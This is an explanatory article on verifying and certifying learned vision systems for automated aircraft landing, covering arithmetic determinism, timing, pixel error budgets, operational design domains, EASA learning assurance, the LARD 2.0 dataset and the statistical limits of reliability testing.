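Exact agreement between the trained model and the aircraft's copy is hard to achieve, but the safety evidence still holds if the disagreement is small enough. If the trained model's largest test error is E and the copy never differs from it by more than ε, the copy's largest error on the test inputs is at most E + ε. The copy therefore meets a requirement that allows errors up to R whenever ε ≤ R − E.

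Valot and colleagues repeated this for eight measures of error on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, and the strictest limit was a difference of 0.008. The largest difference they measured on an embedded avionics processor was 0.0000007, about ten thousand times smaller. Versions with 10-bit and 12-bit integers exceeded the limit. The processor results are strong evidence that rounding is manageable for small numerical networks. However, they checked the limit on 4,288 samples and did not prove it for every input, and the network doesn't process images.

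Modelling the differences as random noise is the least attractive choice. Engineers often assume such noise follows a bell curve, but Shanmugavelu and colleagues found a summation method whose noise did not.

### Timing

A correct output can arrive late. At the simulated approach speed of 36 metres per second, an extra delay of 50 milliseconds means the aircraft has moved another 1.8 metres since the image was taken. Delays vary because processor cores compete for memory and operating systems interrupt one task to run another. Logging the time from image to output reveals this variation, but the longest logged delay may not be the longest possible.

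Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, remove most of this freedom before the aircraft flies. Their tool treats each layer of the network as a task, assigns it to a core, and fixes the order of execution. No task interrupts another, and none starts until its inputs have arrived. A separate analysis estimates each task's worst-case execution time, from which engineers can bound the time for the whole network. The weak point is competition for shared memory. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues don't study it but add a margin to cover it, so the bound holds only if that margin is large enough. They target small and medium-sized networks on ordinary processors because they think aviation isn't yet ready for the dedicated accelerators that large vision networks tend to use.

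### Sampling and learning in flight

Some algorithms use random numbers on purpose. In Monte Carlo dropout, the program passes the same image through the network several times, randomly switching off some neurons each time, and treats the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) mentions Monte Carlo dropout among the ways to make learned decision-making safer.

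Engineers can usually detect sampling by running one image twice or searching the code for a random number generator. When a detector samples, a test case has no single result. If the detector misses an obstacle in 2% of runs on a given image, thirty runs on that image will all succeed about 55% of the time. Engineers can remove the variation by restarting the generator from the same seed for every image, which makes the detector a fixed function again. Otherwise they have to state the requirement as a probability and repeat the test enough times to estimate it.

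Learning in service can make behavior vary even when the system contains no randomness. Given the same history of images, a learning system could end up with the same parameters every time. But no two aircraft share a history, so each aircraft's parameters soon differ from the ones engineers verified. Comparing the parameter file before and after a flight detects this change. The FAA concludes that nobody can qualify each version of such a system, so the safety argument has to cover the learning process. The agency treats this as a research topic and suggests that it may need new rules, such as recurrent certification. For now, developers can keep the benefit of learning without this problem by collecting data in service, retraining on the ground, and releasing a new frozen model.

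### Noise from the sensor and the surroundings

No two pictures of an empty landing pad match exactly, even from the same camera, because electronic noise, shimmering air and moving shadows change the pixels. A deterministic network will therefore report a slightly different position for each picture. Wind adds to this variation by moving the aircraft, which changes the next image. Engineers can measure the variation by recording the same scene repeatedly, but they cannot remove it.

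Baheri and colleagues propose using limits on the aircraft's position, speed and acceleration and on the wind to compute a reachable set, which contains every path the aircraft could take over the next 5 to 20 seconds. The calculation is too slow to do in flight, so they store the results in lookup tables. If the set touches an obstacle, the system can switch to a backup controller. The guarantee holds only while the wind stays within the assumed limits, and the analysis excludes other aircraft that are neither controllable nor predictable, some of which would be present at a busy vertiport.

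### Two ways to model what remains

Engineers need mathematics to describe the nondeterminism they cannot remove. A Markov chain describes it with probabilities. It has a set of states and, for each pair of states s and s′, a probability P(s, s′) of moving from s to s′ in one step. The probabilities out of each state add up to 1, and they depend only on the current state, not on how the system reached it.

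This example models an air taxi on final approach, using three states and one step per second. The numbers are invented and far worse than any real aircraft's.

| Current state | Next: on path | Next: off path | Next: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| On path | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Off path | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The aircraft starts on the path, so it can't be unsafe after one second. After two seconds, the probability that it is unsafe is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. Repeating the calculation for a 30-second approach gives about 0.0062. Here, "verified" means the calculated probability is below a stated limit. With a limit of 1% per approach, the design passes.

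Alternatively, the engineer can leave the choice unresolved by listing which states can follow each state, without giving probabilities. An aircraft that is on path can stay on path or go off path, and an aircraft that is off path can move to any of the three states. "Verified" then means that no possible sequence reaches the unsafe state. The same design fails this test because the aircraft can go from on path to off path to unsafe. For the design to pass, the designer would have to eliminate that last step, perhaps by making the aircraft climb away early enough whenever it leaves the path.

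A Markov decision process combines the two. Each state offers one or more options, and each option has its own probabilities. Suppose the "off path" row in the table applies in calm air, and the probabilities in gusts are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The model doesn't specify how often gusts occur, because that is unknown. "Verified" now means that the limit holds for the worst possible sequence of options. If gusts occur whenever the aircraft is off the path, the probability of becoming unsafe within 30 seconds rises to about 0.042, so the design fails the 1% limit.

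When the options are the aircraft's own manoeuvres, designers use the same mathematics to find the best one in each state instead of the worst. Baheri and colleagues note, for example, that ACAS X, the new generation of airborne collision avoidance, is modelled as a Markov decision process.

Checking a design against every possible state tends to reject safe designs, because a strong enough wind makes almost any state possible. Checking it with probabilities can approve unsafe designs if the numbers are wrong, and perception errors make this likely. A network that misreads a landing pad in low sun will probably misread the next image too, so a Markov chain that treats errors in each second as independent will underestimate long runs of errors. Adding "low sun" to the chain's states helps, but this approach only covers conditions that someone anticipated.

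### Why a deterministic network is still hard to verify

Even when a network is frozen, its arithmetic repeats to the last bit, and it always finishes on time, aviation's usual checks reveal little about it. Code coverage is one example. In a common type of layer, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on that sum or zero, whichever is larger. The code is a loop containing one decision, which tests whether the sum is above zero. A single image will normally produce both outcomes thousands of times. One test can therefore achieve full MC/DC on this code, and would do so just as well if every trained parameter were replaced with a random number.

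Researchers have tried measuring test coverage by neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is complete when the tests have activated every neuron at least once. Goodloe considers this easy to achieve but "not very meaningful". The pattern of active and inactive neurons, together with the parameters, determines the network's output. A network with 1,000 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such patterns, and a test set could activate every neuron while covering only a handful of them.

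Traceability fails for a learned model because its lowest-level requirements, the FAA explains, are the trained algorithm itself. Engineers can trace the code to the description of the network, which shows that the programmers copied it correctly, but they can trace it no further. Agogino and colleagues place this break in traceability between the general requirements and the training data, particularly for perception. Failure analysis is also harder, because designers may be unable to list the ways the network could go wrong.

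Testing also relies on a system responding similarly to similar inputs, so that one test can stand for many. Image networks can violate this because they add up so many numbers. If one neuron weighted all 8 million pixels of the simulated landing camera, shifting each pixel by a thousandth of its range in the direction that raises the sum would change the total by 8,000 times the average size of a weight. A person looking at the picture would not notice the shift. Real networks combine pixels in smaller groups, but small changes can still accumulate from layer to layer.

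Engineers can at least define the property they want, which is local robustness. A network N is locally robust at an image x₀ if N(x) = N(x₀) for every image x within a distance δ of x₀. Mathematicians can try to prove that a network has this property, but a proof would not show that its answers are right, since a detector that always reports "no pad" is robust everywhere. The property also should not hold at decision boundaries, where the answer is supposed to change, so Agogino and colleagues exempt them.

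A test score measures a model's performance only on images like those in the test set. Agogino and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on the true range of inputs in use. Nobody has the true range, so engineers use the test data instead. This works if the test images are independent of the training images and come from the same distribution. Agogino and colleagues warn that conditions in service are rarely identical to those in development, and that performance is typically worse when they differ. Rerunning the old tests can't reveal that loss, even if the results repeat exactly.

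### Goodloe's argument about specifications

Goodloe traces most of these difficulties to the lack of an actionable specification. Engineers often turn to machine learning because they can't write one. He asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird or a cardinal. A developer may have many gigabytes of labelled bird pictures and still be unable to answer that question.

He then argues that testing, proof and monitoring each need a definition of correct output. A test needs an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is right, and there isn't one for inputs outside the labelled examples. A proof has to show that every input x in a domain D gives an output y satisfying a property φ(x, y), so somebody must first write down φ. A monitor can check during flight that an aircraft stays inside a boundary, but not that a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. He thinks explanations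 of a network's decisions help developers find faults and investigators reconstruct accidents, but don't show beforehand that the system is safe. Licensing a network like a pilot fails because a licence also relies on human maturity and supervised experience, which nobody knows how to measure in software.

Goodloe concludes that engineers should build the systems they can specify. His main example is ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. Engineers already knew how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can specify what a learned version must do. A learned fuel management system would also qualify. Where a component has no specification of its own, engineers may be able to specify safe operation using other parts of the system. He regards perception as a basic research problem for the foreseeable future.

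The argument is strongest for functions that recognise things. Alves and colleagues also support it, writing that arguably the most important reason to use machine learning is that the desired behaviour cannot be written as explicit logic. If so, the functions that most need machine learning will usually be the hardest to specify.

The argument is weaker for functions that measure things, such as a network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to a pad. The property φ is easy to write, since it only requires the estimate to be within two metres of the true position. During a test flight, surveyed ground points and precise satellite positioning can supply the true position, so testers have an oracle. But they can't define D, because no formula separates images of a pad in daylight from all other arrangements of pixels. A pixel array also doesn't contain the true position that φ refers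 to. Such a requirement is therefore testable but not provable in the form Goodloe gives. His division between actionable and non-actionable specifications leaves out this middle category, which includes much of what an air taxi needs for landing.

Obstacle detection is closer to his bird classifier. People can label each test image as clear or blocked, and engineers can set a maximum miss rate. Valot and colleagues suggest more generally that measures of error on a dataset could become formal software requirements. Such a requirement can be checked, but the difficulty is then in choosing the images. A detector can meet its limit on 100,000 images and still miss a folded wheelchair because none of them contained one.

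For perception, Goodloe sees promise in topological data analysis, which looks for stable shapes in large datasets. One technique, persistent homology, can be pictured as drawing a small ball around every data point and letting the balls grow. As they grow, clusters merge, and loops appear and then close up. Features that last through a wide range of ball sizes probably reflect real structure, while short-lived ones are probably noise. If images of landing pads have such lasting features, a correct network should behave consistently with them, and engineers could check this by testing, proof or monitoring. Goodloe presents this as basic research that will take time. Even if it succeeds, the features will describe only the images in the dataset, so a dataset with no snow-covered pads could not yield a specification for landing on one.

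## Setting the requirements, the operating conditions and the data

Engineers cannot test the instruction "see the runway", so they replace it with a limit on how many pixels the network may be wrong by. They derive that limit from how far the aircraft may stray from its intended path. They also state the conditions in which the limit must hold and collect labelled images that cover those conditions. This gives them a measurable substitute for the definition of a runway that Goodloe finds missing.

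### From metres to pixels

*LARD 2.0* and *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) both describe a typical system for landing on a runway, which works in three stages. One network draws a box around the runway, and the software crops the image to that box. A second network finds the runway's corners in the cropped image. The software then uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's pose from those corners and their surveyed positions on the ground. The crop has to contain the whole runway, but resizing too large a crop reduces accuracy. The box therefore needs a requirement that it contain every corner, and the corners need a limit on their error in pixels.

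To find that limit, suppose an aircraft 1,000 metres from the runway threshold may be at most 5 metres to either side of its intended path. The network's share of those 5 metres is whatever remains after accounting for the other sources. The 5 metres and most of the shares below are illustrative.

| Source of error | Limit | Sideways error at 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|
| Control (the aircraft follows its guidance imperfectly) | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
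| Camera (pointing direction) | 0.05° | 0.9 m |
| Geometry (surveyed corner positions) | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| Delay (while drifting sideways at 2 m/s) | 0.1 s | 0.2 m |
| Network (corner positions in the image) | to be found | 1.6 m |

Take the camera that the LARD 2.0 researchers simulate, which spreads 1,024 pixels across a 60° view. Its focal length, expressed in pixels, is

f = 512 ÷ tan 30° ≈ 887

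An error of e pixels at a distance of Z metres then becomes a sideways error of Z × e ÷ f metres. At 1,000 metres, one pixel of error equals 1.13 metres, so the network's limit of 1.6 metres equals 1.4 pixels. One pixel of error grows from 0.3 metres at a distance of 280 metres to 6.8 metres at 6,000 metres, so engineers need a separate pixel limit for each band of distance.

This calculation assumes that both near corners are off by the same amount in the same direction. If only one is wrong and the software averages the two, the sideways error halves, but the runway also appears wider or narrower than it is. A runway 45 metres wide spans about 40 pixels at this range. Misplacing one corner by 4 pixels changes the apparent width by a tenth, and software that estimates distance from the width would be wrong by about 100 metres.

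The table adds the errors as if they all reached their limits together. This is safer than adding their squares, which would increase the network's share to about 4.5 metres, or 4 pixels, but would assume that the errors are random and independent. A misaligned camera stays misaligned for the whole approach, and a network's errors also tend to persist from image to image.

The shares also affect one another. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) reports that an aircraft could land acceptably from a smaller range of starting positions when it used a vision-based estimator. The estimator usually failed when the aircraft oscillated so severely that the runway left the image. A budget like this one is a starting point that engineers have to check later in the closed loop.

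Engineers can measure the camera's share of the position error before flight. *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility* (2023) estimates the camera's focal length and optical centre, then uses them to reconstruct the positions of ground markers at known locations. It carries the remaining uncertainty into the position estimate.

The worked example also assumes that another sensor supplies the aircraft's heading. Without one, the software must compare the near and far corners to distinguish a sideways shift from a turn of the nose. With a 3,000-metre runway this adds little error, since a one-pixel error at the near corners produces a position error of 1.5 metres instead of 1.1. With an 11-metre pad seen from 1,000 metres away, the near and far edges move almost identically in the image, and the same pixel error produces a position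 error of about 100 metres. Even at 100 metres from the pad, the position error is 1.1 metres, ten times as large as with a known heading. A vertiport system therefore needs a separate heading source with its own error limit.

### When a corner is simply wrong

A limit on ordinary error does not cover a network that mistakes some other edge for the end of the runway. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, adapt a method from satellite navigation to this case. They calculate a protection level, a bound on pose error that holds with a stated probability even when a corner is faulty and nobody has noticed. The system is usable while this bound stays below the alert limit, the largest error the operation can tolerate. For each direction of position or rotation, the bound is

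PL = g × λ + k × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the pose estimate caused by ordinary pixel noise, and k is the number of standard deviations needed to meet the allowed risk. λ measures the largest fault that a consistency check might miss, and g converts λ into the pose error that the worst such fault would cause. Both parts of the sum are proportional to the pixel noise, so halving the noise halves the bound.

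The consistency check depends on spare measurements. Four corners give eight pixel coordinates and a full pose has six unknowns, so the check can handle only one faulty corner. If another sensor supplies the orientation, three unknowns remain and the check can handle two. The fault rate is the weak point, because satellite operators have years of records but, as Bruvik and colleagues note, no comparable record exists for networks that locate corners. Bruvik and colleagues also assume that corners fail independently, which is doubtful because one patch of glare could hide two corners.

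The bound also depends on the network estimating its own pixel uncertainty correctly. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) is somewhat encouraging, because its bell-curve estimates were substantially better calibrated on landing images. The paper attributes this to the constrained geometry of an approach, where runway corners are seldom hidden.

### Limits on missed detections and delay

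When the network misses the runway in one image, the filter can rely briefly on the inertial sensors. The requirement should therefore limit how long consecutive misses can last. For example, two detectors can each miss 1% of the images in a 100-second approach. If one detector's misses are spread evenly, they will hardly affect the filter's output, but the other may lose the runway for one second just before touchdown.

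For an obstacle on the pad, engineers can derive the limit from the safety target. Suppose an air taxi makes four landings per flight hour, something blocks the pad on one landing in 10,000, and every miss is catastrophic. If m is the probability of missing the obstacle throughout an approach, the airliner limit requires

4 × 10⁻⁴ × m ≤ 10⁻⁹

so m can be at most 2.5 in a million, which would take more than a million staged landings to demonstrate. If sensors at the vertiport independently caught 999 of every 1,000 blocked pads, the aircraft could miss one in 400. The design of the vertiport therefore changes what the network has to achieve.

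The budget's 0.1-second limit accounts only for sideways drift. The aircraft also moves forward in that time, but software can correct for this if each image has an accurate time stamp. If the system relies on this correction, the requirement should limit the uncertainty in the delay as well as its length.

### Writing the operational design domain

All these limits apply only within stated conditions. EASA uses two terms for these conditions in its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, 2024). The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the whole system must work. The operational design domain (ODD) refines it for the learned component and adds conditions that matter only to that component, such as image brightness and contrast. An ODD can be narrower than the operational domain, in which case the rest of the system has to cover the difference.

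The table compares the domain behind *LARD 2.0* with an invented one for an air taxi.

| Condition | Runway, *LARD 2.0* | Vertiport, invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 6,000 to 280 m before the threshold | 960 to 20 m from the pad |
| Vertical approach angle | 1.8° to 5.2° | 7° to 11° |
| Sideways angle | Within 3° of the centreline | Within 3° of the approach path |
| Roll | Up to 30° far out, 10° close in | Up to 10° |
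| Light and weather | "Optimal" weather | Sun at least 10° above the horizon, visibility at least 5 km, no rain or snow falling |
| Surface | Runways with painted threshold stripes, at major airports | Paved pad 11 to 15 m across, standard marking, no snow cover |

The ranges depend on one another. A sideways angle of 3° allows the aircraft to be 314 metres off the centreline at 6,000 metres but only 15 metres off at 280 metres. The 9° descent that Kawamura and colleagues simulated is well outside the runway domain, so a detector tested only on that domain would have no evidence to support its use on an air taxi's approach, even to an ordinary runway.

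A domain defined by "optimal" weather is too vague to test, because two engineers could disagree about whether the network has to handle a slightly hazy picture. They could also struggle to sort images into those inside and outside the domain, or excuse each failure by deciding afterwards that the conditions were unsuitable. Measurable limits on sun angle, visibility and contrast prevent most of these problems. EASA accepts that some conditions have to be described in words, and it asks specialists to review them. It does not prescribe a method for deriving the domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) tries to fill this gap by deriving the domain from a description of how the aircraft will operate.

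A network can still give answers outside its operational design domain (ODD). LARD 2.0 defines an extended band just outside the ODD, where a value exceeds its normal range but stays within twice the limit. A detector trained only on runways inside the ODD still found 4,632 of the 8,178 test runways in the band. Training on runways from both regions raised this to 7,808, but the detector's score inside the ODD fell from 0.70 to 0.63 because the scoring treated the extra detections as false alarms. The ODD marks where engineers have evidence but doesn't control where the network gives answers, so separate software has to check in flight whether the aircraft is still inside it.

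### From conditions to images

Engineers can turn an ODD into a sampling plan by dividing each condition's range into bands and collecting images for each combination. EASA describes this as cutting the input space into boxes and counting the images in each. Six conditions with five bands each give 15,625 boxes, and eight give 390,625. EASA also asks engineers to evaluate performance over every pair of conditions, which is more manageable because six conditions form 15 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 375 in all. However, testing pairs could miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, a wet runway and a steep approach coincide.

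LARD 2.0 splits the approach into three segments by distance. For each runway, it uses ten random camera positions per segment, spread evenly over the allowed ranges, and renders every view with five image sources. Three are virtual globes built from satellite pictures (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two are flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). The dataset covers about 980 runways at 260 of the 300 busiest airports. This would have given almost 150,000 images, but about 110,000 passed quality control. Some of the rejected views were ones that the terrain model placed inside a hillside, so airports in hilly country probably lost the most images. Only about two of the thirty views of each runway from each source fall in the last 500 metres of the range, where the tightest position limits usually apply.

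Sampling evenly across the ranges also differs from normal use, because most real approaches stay near the middle. Suppose a detector misses 10% of runways near the edges of the domain and 0.1% elsewhere. If half the test images come from near the edges, it misses about 5% in the test. If only 2% of real approaches go there, it misses about 0.3% in service. Both figures are useful, but engineers have to say which one the requirement refers to.

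The images must then be divided between training and testing, and a random split is a mistake. An aircraft flying at 36 metres per second moves only 1.2 metres between images taken at 30 per second, so a random split would put near-copies of the training images into the test set. EASA's guidance for safety-related applications requires that the two sets have no data point in common. Read literally, that requirement would allow a random split of one flight, but a detector tested this way can score well on its test set and much worse on a runway it has never seen. LARD 2.0 avoids this problem by assigning half the airports to training and half to testing.

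Wrong labels are harder to notice. The researchers started from a public database of runway corners, whose positions were typically off by a few metres. A 3-metre error is 2.7 pixels at a distance of 1,000 metres, almost twice the network's share of the budget above, and 9.5 pixels at 280 metres. If the same database labels the training and test images, the network can learn the offset and still score well. Engineers would see the error as a steady bias at one runway if they compared the network's output with precise satellite positions.

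To correct the labels, the researchers placed a virtual camera above each threshold, pointing straight down. They trained a detector on 500 hand-labelled threshold markings, used it to find the corners, and converted the pixel positions back into coordinates. They had to repeat this for each image source because the same coordinates can fall on different spots in different simulators. The method is efficient, but if the detector misplaces a corner, the labels will be wrong in every image of that runway end from that source.

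### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Learning assurance is EASA's term for the planned work that gives confidence in a trained model. It has to show, to an adequate level of confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements, generalises and is robust. Conventional development follows a V-shaped process, in which engineers refine requirements into code down one side and test back up the other. EASA keeps the V for the rest of the system but uses a W-shaped process for the learned component, with one V for training the model and another for putting it on the aircraft.

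The first V starts with the component's requirements, its ODD and data quality requirements, such as label accuracy, the origin of each image and the independence of the data sets. Engineers then collect, label and clean the images and divide them into sets for training, tuning (called the validation set) and testing. Before training, they record the network's structure, its loss function and the performance they expect, which makes it harder to adjust the target to fit the result. After training, they measure performance on the test set and check how the network responds to sensor noise, unusual cases and bad weather. If the network fails and they change the data or the settings, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

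The second V begins when engineers freeze the network and convert it for the aircraft's processor. They rerun the test set on the converted version and explain any difference from the original's results. They then test it with the processor, camera and neighbouring systems connected.

Near the end, engineers check the data separately. They ask again whether they defined the ODD correctly, whether all three data sets meet their requirements, and whether the test set covers the whole domain. EASA holds that they can begin this check before verifying the network on its target processor but can complete it only afterward. The check matters because the earlier steps all rely on the same images, so a network could pass every one of them with a test set that contained no winter scenes.

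EASA illustrates the process with a landing aid from Daedalean, which locates the runway for pilots of small aircraft in good daytime visibility. Its developers marked the four runway corners in every image and checked the labels by review and statistical sampling. They split the data by runway and by landing. An independent group created the test set, and nobody labelled it until the test phase. However, the project did not set out complete system requirements, and its flight tests ran on uncertified graphics processors. The example therefore supports the data steps better than the two ends of the W.

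Issue 02 covers only systems that assist a person or act under a person's full oversight, so it also excludes a pilotless air taxi. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, dates Proposed Issue 03 to 3 June 2026. According to EASA's (2026) announcement, which invited comments until 12 August, the new issue extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human may supervise remotely or be absent, and adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. The new issue remains guidance, separate from EASA's rulemaking. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of its opening chapters, reports that the W now covers scenarios and knowledge bases as well as data. It also reports that EASA treats the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers who cannot trace an output to a written rule would instead show that it arose inside the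 domain they had tested. If so, a vague ODD would undermine both the tests and the argument that replaces traceability.

### How much data is enough

EASA's Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) looked for practical ways to meet these objectives. It studied whether data are complete and representative, whether a model's performance will generalise, and whether the model and the learning algorithm are robust. According to EASA's announcement of the final report, the project assessed methods and tools on complex aviation uses and proposed a development pipeline that follows the W.

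According to early findings that EASA cites, engineers have to judge the completeness of a data set case by case, with several methods and a great deal of expert work. One method, principal component analysis, finds the few directions in which the data vary most and plots every image along two or three of them. Empty areas in the plot suggest missing conditions, and dense clusters suggest too many similar images. But a condition that changes the image only slightly, such as a small obstacle on the pad, may not show up in the plot. Other methods compare the training and test sets image by image, or use entropy, a measure of information content, to find regions so complex that the data set probably under-represents them.

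EASA also asks developers for a numerical bound on the generalisation gap between development and service. A classical result gives

gap < √[ (d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n ]

where n is the number of training images and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The quantity d, the VC dimension, measures how complicated a set of answers the model family can fit. For d of one million, a modest figure for an image network, guaranteeing a gap below one percentage point would take more than 100 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks without an unreasonable amount of data. Bounds calculated from test results avoid d, but they need a large test set. For robustness, EASA considers mathematical proof promising but so far limited to the neighbourhood of individual inputs.

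### Synthetic images and real ones

Real landing images are expensive to collect, so developers rely heavily on simulated ones. The usual danger is that a network learns features of the simulator, such as its textures or lighting. The *LARD 2.0* benchmark tests for this by training eleven detectors that differ only in their image sources. Five detectors each used one source, five each used all but one, and one used all five.

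The detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on X-Plane and poorly everywhere else. Bing Maps and ArcGIS both lay flat satellite pictures over terrain, and detectors trained on either one did reasonably well on the other's images but less well on Flight Simulator and Google Earth. Google Earth was the best single source, but the detector trained on all five sources had the best average score. This is good evidence for mixing sources. Developers can also test a network on a source left out of training, where a sharp fall in score suggests that it has learned features specific to the simulators it was trained on.

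The benchmark doesn't measure the gap between synthetic and real images, because all its images are synthetic. A network might do well on all five sources and still fail on images from a real camera with rain on the lens. The first LARD data set included some hand-labelled footage of real landings. EASA would ideally like the test set to be real data, with synthetic images covering cases such as flight near the aircraft's limits. By that standard, the new data set is better suited to training and comparing detectors than to final verification.

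Its scores also cover only the first stage, which draws a box around the runway. They measure overlap, which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The detector trained only on runways inside the domain scored 0.97 out of 1 when a 50% overlap counted as correct, but 0.81 when 75% was required. A box can meet the 75% threshold while leaving out a quarter of the true box and two of the runway's corners. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the next stage can meet a limit of 1.4 pixels.

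### Vertiports

LARD 2.0 describes public data sets for runway detection as scarce. Vertiport images are even scarcer because so few vertiports exist to photograph, and the LARD 2.0 data set contains none. This shortage leaves some conditions in a sampling plan without images, such as wet pads at dusk. Simulated images can fill these gaps, but nobody can tell how realistic they are without real images for comparison. Helipad images may partly substitute for vertiport images if the ODD accounts for helipads' different markings and surroundings.

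Operators could also make the pad easier to specify. The flight experiments in *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility* used ArUco markers, square black-and-white patterns designed for cameras to recognise, for take-off and landing. Ordinary software can find these patterns without training, and engineers can state exactly what they look like. Markers would remove much of the need for vertiport images for measuring position, but they would not help the aircraft recognise a suitcase left on the pad.

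## Testing, and how much of it a safety claim needs

Once engineers have a requirement and labelled images, they can run the network on the images and count its failures. If they find none, the strength of that evidence depends on how many independent trials they ran. A manufacturer could realistically do enough testing to support a claim of one failure in 100,000 flight hours, but not one in a billion. Simulation helps engineers find failures much faster, but it introduces additional assumptions.

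### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes and no failures, engineers can rule out any p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest p they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

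n ≈ 3 ÷ p

Claiming a failure rate below p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p trials without a failure. The same rule works for flight hours if failures occur at a constant average rate.

The limit for a major failure is 1 in 100,000 flight hours, for which the rule requires 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, would take about a year to fly that many. The catastrophic limit for airliners is one in a billion flight hours, for which the rule requires 3 billion hours, and the same fleet would take more than 10,000 years.

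If one failure occurs and nobody changes the system, the requirement rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p. If engineers retrain the network to fix the failure, the count starts again. A system also has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. A system with a true failure rate of exactly p would fail the demonstration 95% of the time, and one with a rate one-tenth of that would still fail about 26% of the time.

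Testing can show that a system meets some perception requirements. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) includes an industrial case study of a system for taxiing, take-off and landing. The system must find the correct runway exit with a probability above 99%, which takes about 300 trials to demonstrate. It must also detect an intruder on the runway before the distance becomes unsafe, with a probability above 99.99%. Demonstrating this takes about 30,000 trials, each with an intruder on the runway, so most would have to be simulated.

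### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no statistical method gets around this limit. They first explained why software can have a failure rate at all, given that it never wears out. The program is fixed, but its surroundings feed it unpredictable inputs, so its errors appear at random times. If it fails on each input with probability p and receives K inputs an hour, its probability of failing within t hours is

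1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

A frozen network fits this description too.

Their example is a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or one every 10 billion hours on average. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is also too few to distinguish this system from one ten times worse. To do that with small risks of error in either direction, testers would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

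Butler and Finelli then examined ways to shorten the test. In one, engineers fix each bug as they find it, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. In one program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. But to meet the target at ten inputs a second, the program could fail on only about 3 in every million billion inputs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take 340,000 years.

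Running tests faster than real time works for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing would take about 1.3 years. But flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, and landing cameras commonly deliver 30 images a second.

Redundancy can lower the failure rate, but how much depends on whether the programs fail independently. Suppose three separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and vote on every answer. If their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. An experiment can expose shared failures when they are common, but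 it can't confirm independence at the rates aviation needs, because the shared failures would be too rare to observe. For the same reason, testing can't confirm at those rates that two pad detectors trained on the same images fail independently.

Later writers largely accept the limit. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

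One way to reduce the testing needed is to argue that a carefully developed program may contain no faults. The probability of failure is the chance that the program has a fault, multiplied by its failure rate if it does. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault and a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the result is 1 in 100 million. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that this argument can work for learned models, because people find failures in them too easily. Even the best possible network would make some errors on images that two people would label differently.

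Designers can also reduce how reliable the network has to be. In the earlier example of an obstacle on the pad, adding sensors at the vertiport cuts the number of staged landings needed from 1.2 million to 1,200. This is the most practical answer to Butler and Finelli, but it relies on the two systems failing independently. Independence is more plausible for a ground sensor and an airborne camera than for two similar networks, though fog could blind both.

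### Why images are not independent trials

Suppose a detector processes 600 frames on each of 500 approaches and makes no errors. If each frame is a trial, there are 300,000 trials, and the bound is 3 ÷ 300,000, or 1 error in 100,000 frames. If each approach is a trial, there are only 500, and the bound is 3 ÷ 500, or 6 failures in 1,000 approaches.

Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so errors on them tend to occur together. Counting each frame as an independent trial ignores this. In the extreme case, the detector fails on every frame of an approach or on none, depending on the conditions that day. The 600 frames then carry no more information than one, and the true error rate could be 6 in 1,000 frames, which is 600 times the claimed limit. The bound per approach holds however strongly the frames within an approach depend on one another.

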